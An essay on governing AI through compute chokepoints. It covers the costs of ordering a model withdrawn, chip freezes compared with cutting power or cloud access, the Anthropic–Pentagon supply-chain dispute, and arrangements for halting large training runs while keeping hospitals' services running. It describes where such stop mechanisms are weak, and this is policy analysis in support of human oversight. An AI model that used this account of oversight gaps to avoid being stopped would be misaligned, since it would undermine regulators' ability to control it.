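Whoever controls a chokepoint can use it for purposes other than safety. China, for example, restricted gallium exports during a trade dispute. A government that can deny computing power to a reckless developer could also deny it to a political opponent or a rival of a company it favours. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute, and recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of which hardware needs control.

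A single site is also a target. The attacks on Ras Laffan removed a third of the world's helium supply. An attack on ASML or TSMC would likewise limit AI, but no safety authority would have chosen the limit, its timing or its effects on hospitals.

Many suppliers can follow common rules without sharing an owner, as thousands of banks do with capital standards. But a bank that cheats mostly endangers itself and its creditors, whereas Amodei warns that a single AI company breaking the rules could put the public at risk. Rules for AI need better inspection than rules for most industries, and ten large developers are easier to inspect than a thousand.

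### When AI becomes too costly to stop

Regulators who require AI services to keep running may find it harder to order one shut down. Suppose they suspect a serious fault in a model that hospitals and banks use, and withdrawing it would cost those users $100 million a day until they switch to an alternative. If switching takes 30 days, withdrawal would cost $3 billion. If the fault could cause $50 billion of damage, withdrawal is worthwhile only when the chance of that damage is above 6 percent.

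If users can adopt a tested substitute in two days, the order costs $200 million, and withdrawal is worthwhile at anything above 0.4 percent. Regulators could then act on much weaker evidence, so resilience makes AI safer for this kind of decision.

The benefit depends on what the continuity rule protects. A rule that a particular model must always be available would make that model harder to withdraw, while a rule that a bank must always be able to make payments would encourage the bank to keep alternatives. British and European oversight of critical cloud suppliers could have either effect if it extends to AI developers.

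A substitute is less useful when the danger is common to all advanced models, because switching to another one would not remove it.

### Limits on the stock and the flow

The conflict between safety and continuity depends heavily on where a control acts.

| What an authority restricts | When training feels it | Effect on services already running |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | About a year later, or more | None at first |
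| New accelerators | Within months | None at first |
| One customer's cloud access | At once | Stops that customer's services |
| Power to a data centre | Within minutes | Stops everything on the site |

A ban on new chips leaves both hospitals' services and existing training clusters running. It limits the size of future training runs, but better algorithms weaken that limit. If a dangerous model needs 150 units of capacity and only 100 exist, a freeze prevents it today. But if the compute it needs halves every year, a developer with access to most of the stock could train it within a year.

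A long freeze would eventually affect essential services too. In the earlier example of a year without new accelerators, essential users who had priority ran short after about 18 months. A shortage would affect them the same way whether a fire or a treaty stopped deliveries. A freeze might slow the growth of their needs, since fewer institutions would adopt AI, but governments relying only on chip supply for safety would eventually have to allow new chips or ration the old ones.

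Cutting off power or cloud access can stop a training run the same day. But cutting power to a data center also interrupts service to every hospital whose queries run there. Cutting cloud access is more precise, because an operator can close one customer's account or stop one job without affecting the rest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier of AI models can also act as a safety control by restricting what customers do with them. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes the dispute. Anthropic let national-security agencies use its model, Claude, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave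 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had made them under two laws. A federal court in California ruled in the company's favour on one. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

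On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires, and that the decision conflicts with the California ruling (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse wrote, so the September ruling still stood.

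The dispute is over a developer's ability to change or withdraw a model. The developer needs this ability in case it finds dangerous behaviour in the model, but to an army in the middle of an operation, the same ability is a chokepoint that someone else controls. The Pentagon could avoid the chokepoint by keeping a fixed copy of the model on its own machines, but then the developer could not repair a fault without the Pentagon's help.

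A contractual limit is a smaller supply risk than a change without warning, because the buyer knows about it in advance and can use another product for the forbidden tasks. The appeals court decided that the department had enough support for its conclusion under the procurement law. It did not have to decide how likely Anthropic was to interfere with a military operation.

The removal order also shows a weakness in relying on suppliers to set safety limits. A buyer with alternatives can replace a supplier that insists on them, and the department gave itself six months to do so. A law banning certain uses would bind every supplier and buyer, so no company's own choice of limits would count as a supply risk. But Congress would have to pass it, probably against the same administration's objections.

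Amodei is asking for government power to block AI models while his company fights the government's decision to exclude one. The two positions are compatible, because his proposal requires a well-defined administrative process and the company alleges in its petition that the Pentagon skipped one. Still, the case is a warning against giving officials the power to block AI before defining the procedure for using it.

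### Stopping a training run while hospitals keep their services

It should be possible to protect essential services while keeping large training runs stoppable, because the two use accelerators differently. A large run needs thousands of accelerators working together over fast links. A copy of a trained model usually fits in one rack or less, so an operator can spread hospitals' queries over many small clusters in several places.

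Few of the necessary arrangements exist yet. An authority would need to know where the large clusters are and roughly what they are running, which it could learn from a chip registry and reports from cloud companies. Operators would have to keep essential services on separate accounts, and preferably in separate halls, so that they could stop one job without affecting the others. Hospitals and payment companies would need reserved capacity and an older, well-tested model ready to run on it. Everyone involved would have to practise, because a stop order that nobody has rehearsed could go as badly as AWS's recovery from its database failure.

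Hardware could enforce part of the separation. One mechanism Sastry and colleagues discuss is a physical limit on how many chips can communicate at high speed. Accelerators with this limit could serve hospitals but could not easily join a large training run. Sastry and colleagues describe some of their ideas as needing fundamental research first, and such a limit would be hard to add to the millions of accelerators already installed.

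The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. In much of modern training, a model produces answers and learns from their scores, so a training cluster can spend most of its time generating answers, as a chatbot does. A developer can also use a finished model to speed up research on the next one, which is why Amodei proposes a waiting period as well as limits on training. Counting accelerators cannot reveal this use, but evaluators inside the company might detect it.

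If only one authority can order a stop, that authority is a single point of failure. Suppose a regulator has a 5 percent chance of failing to order a stop when it should and a 1 percent chance of ordering one when it should not, through error, abuse or a cyberattack. If there are three independent regulators and any two can order a stop, the chance of failing to act falls to 0.7 percent and the chance of a wrongful stop to 0.03 percent. The improvement depends on the regulators being independent. Three agencies that answer to the same president, or rely on the same evaluator's report, would often make the same mistake.
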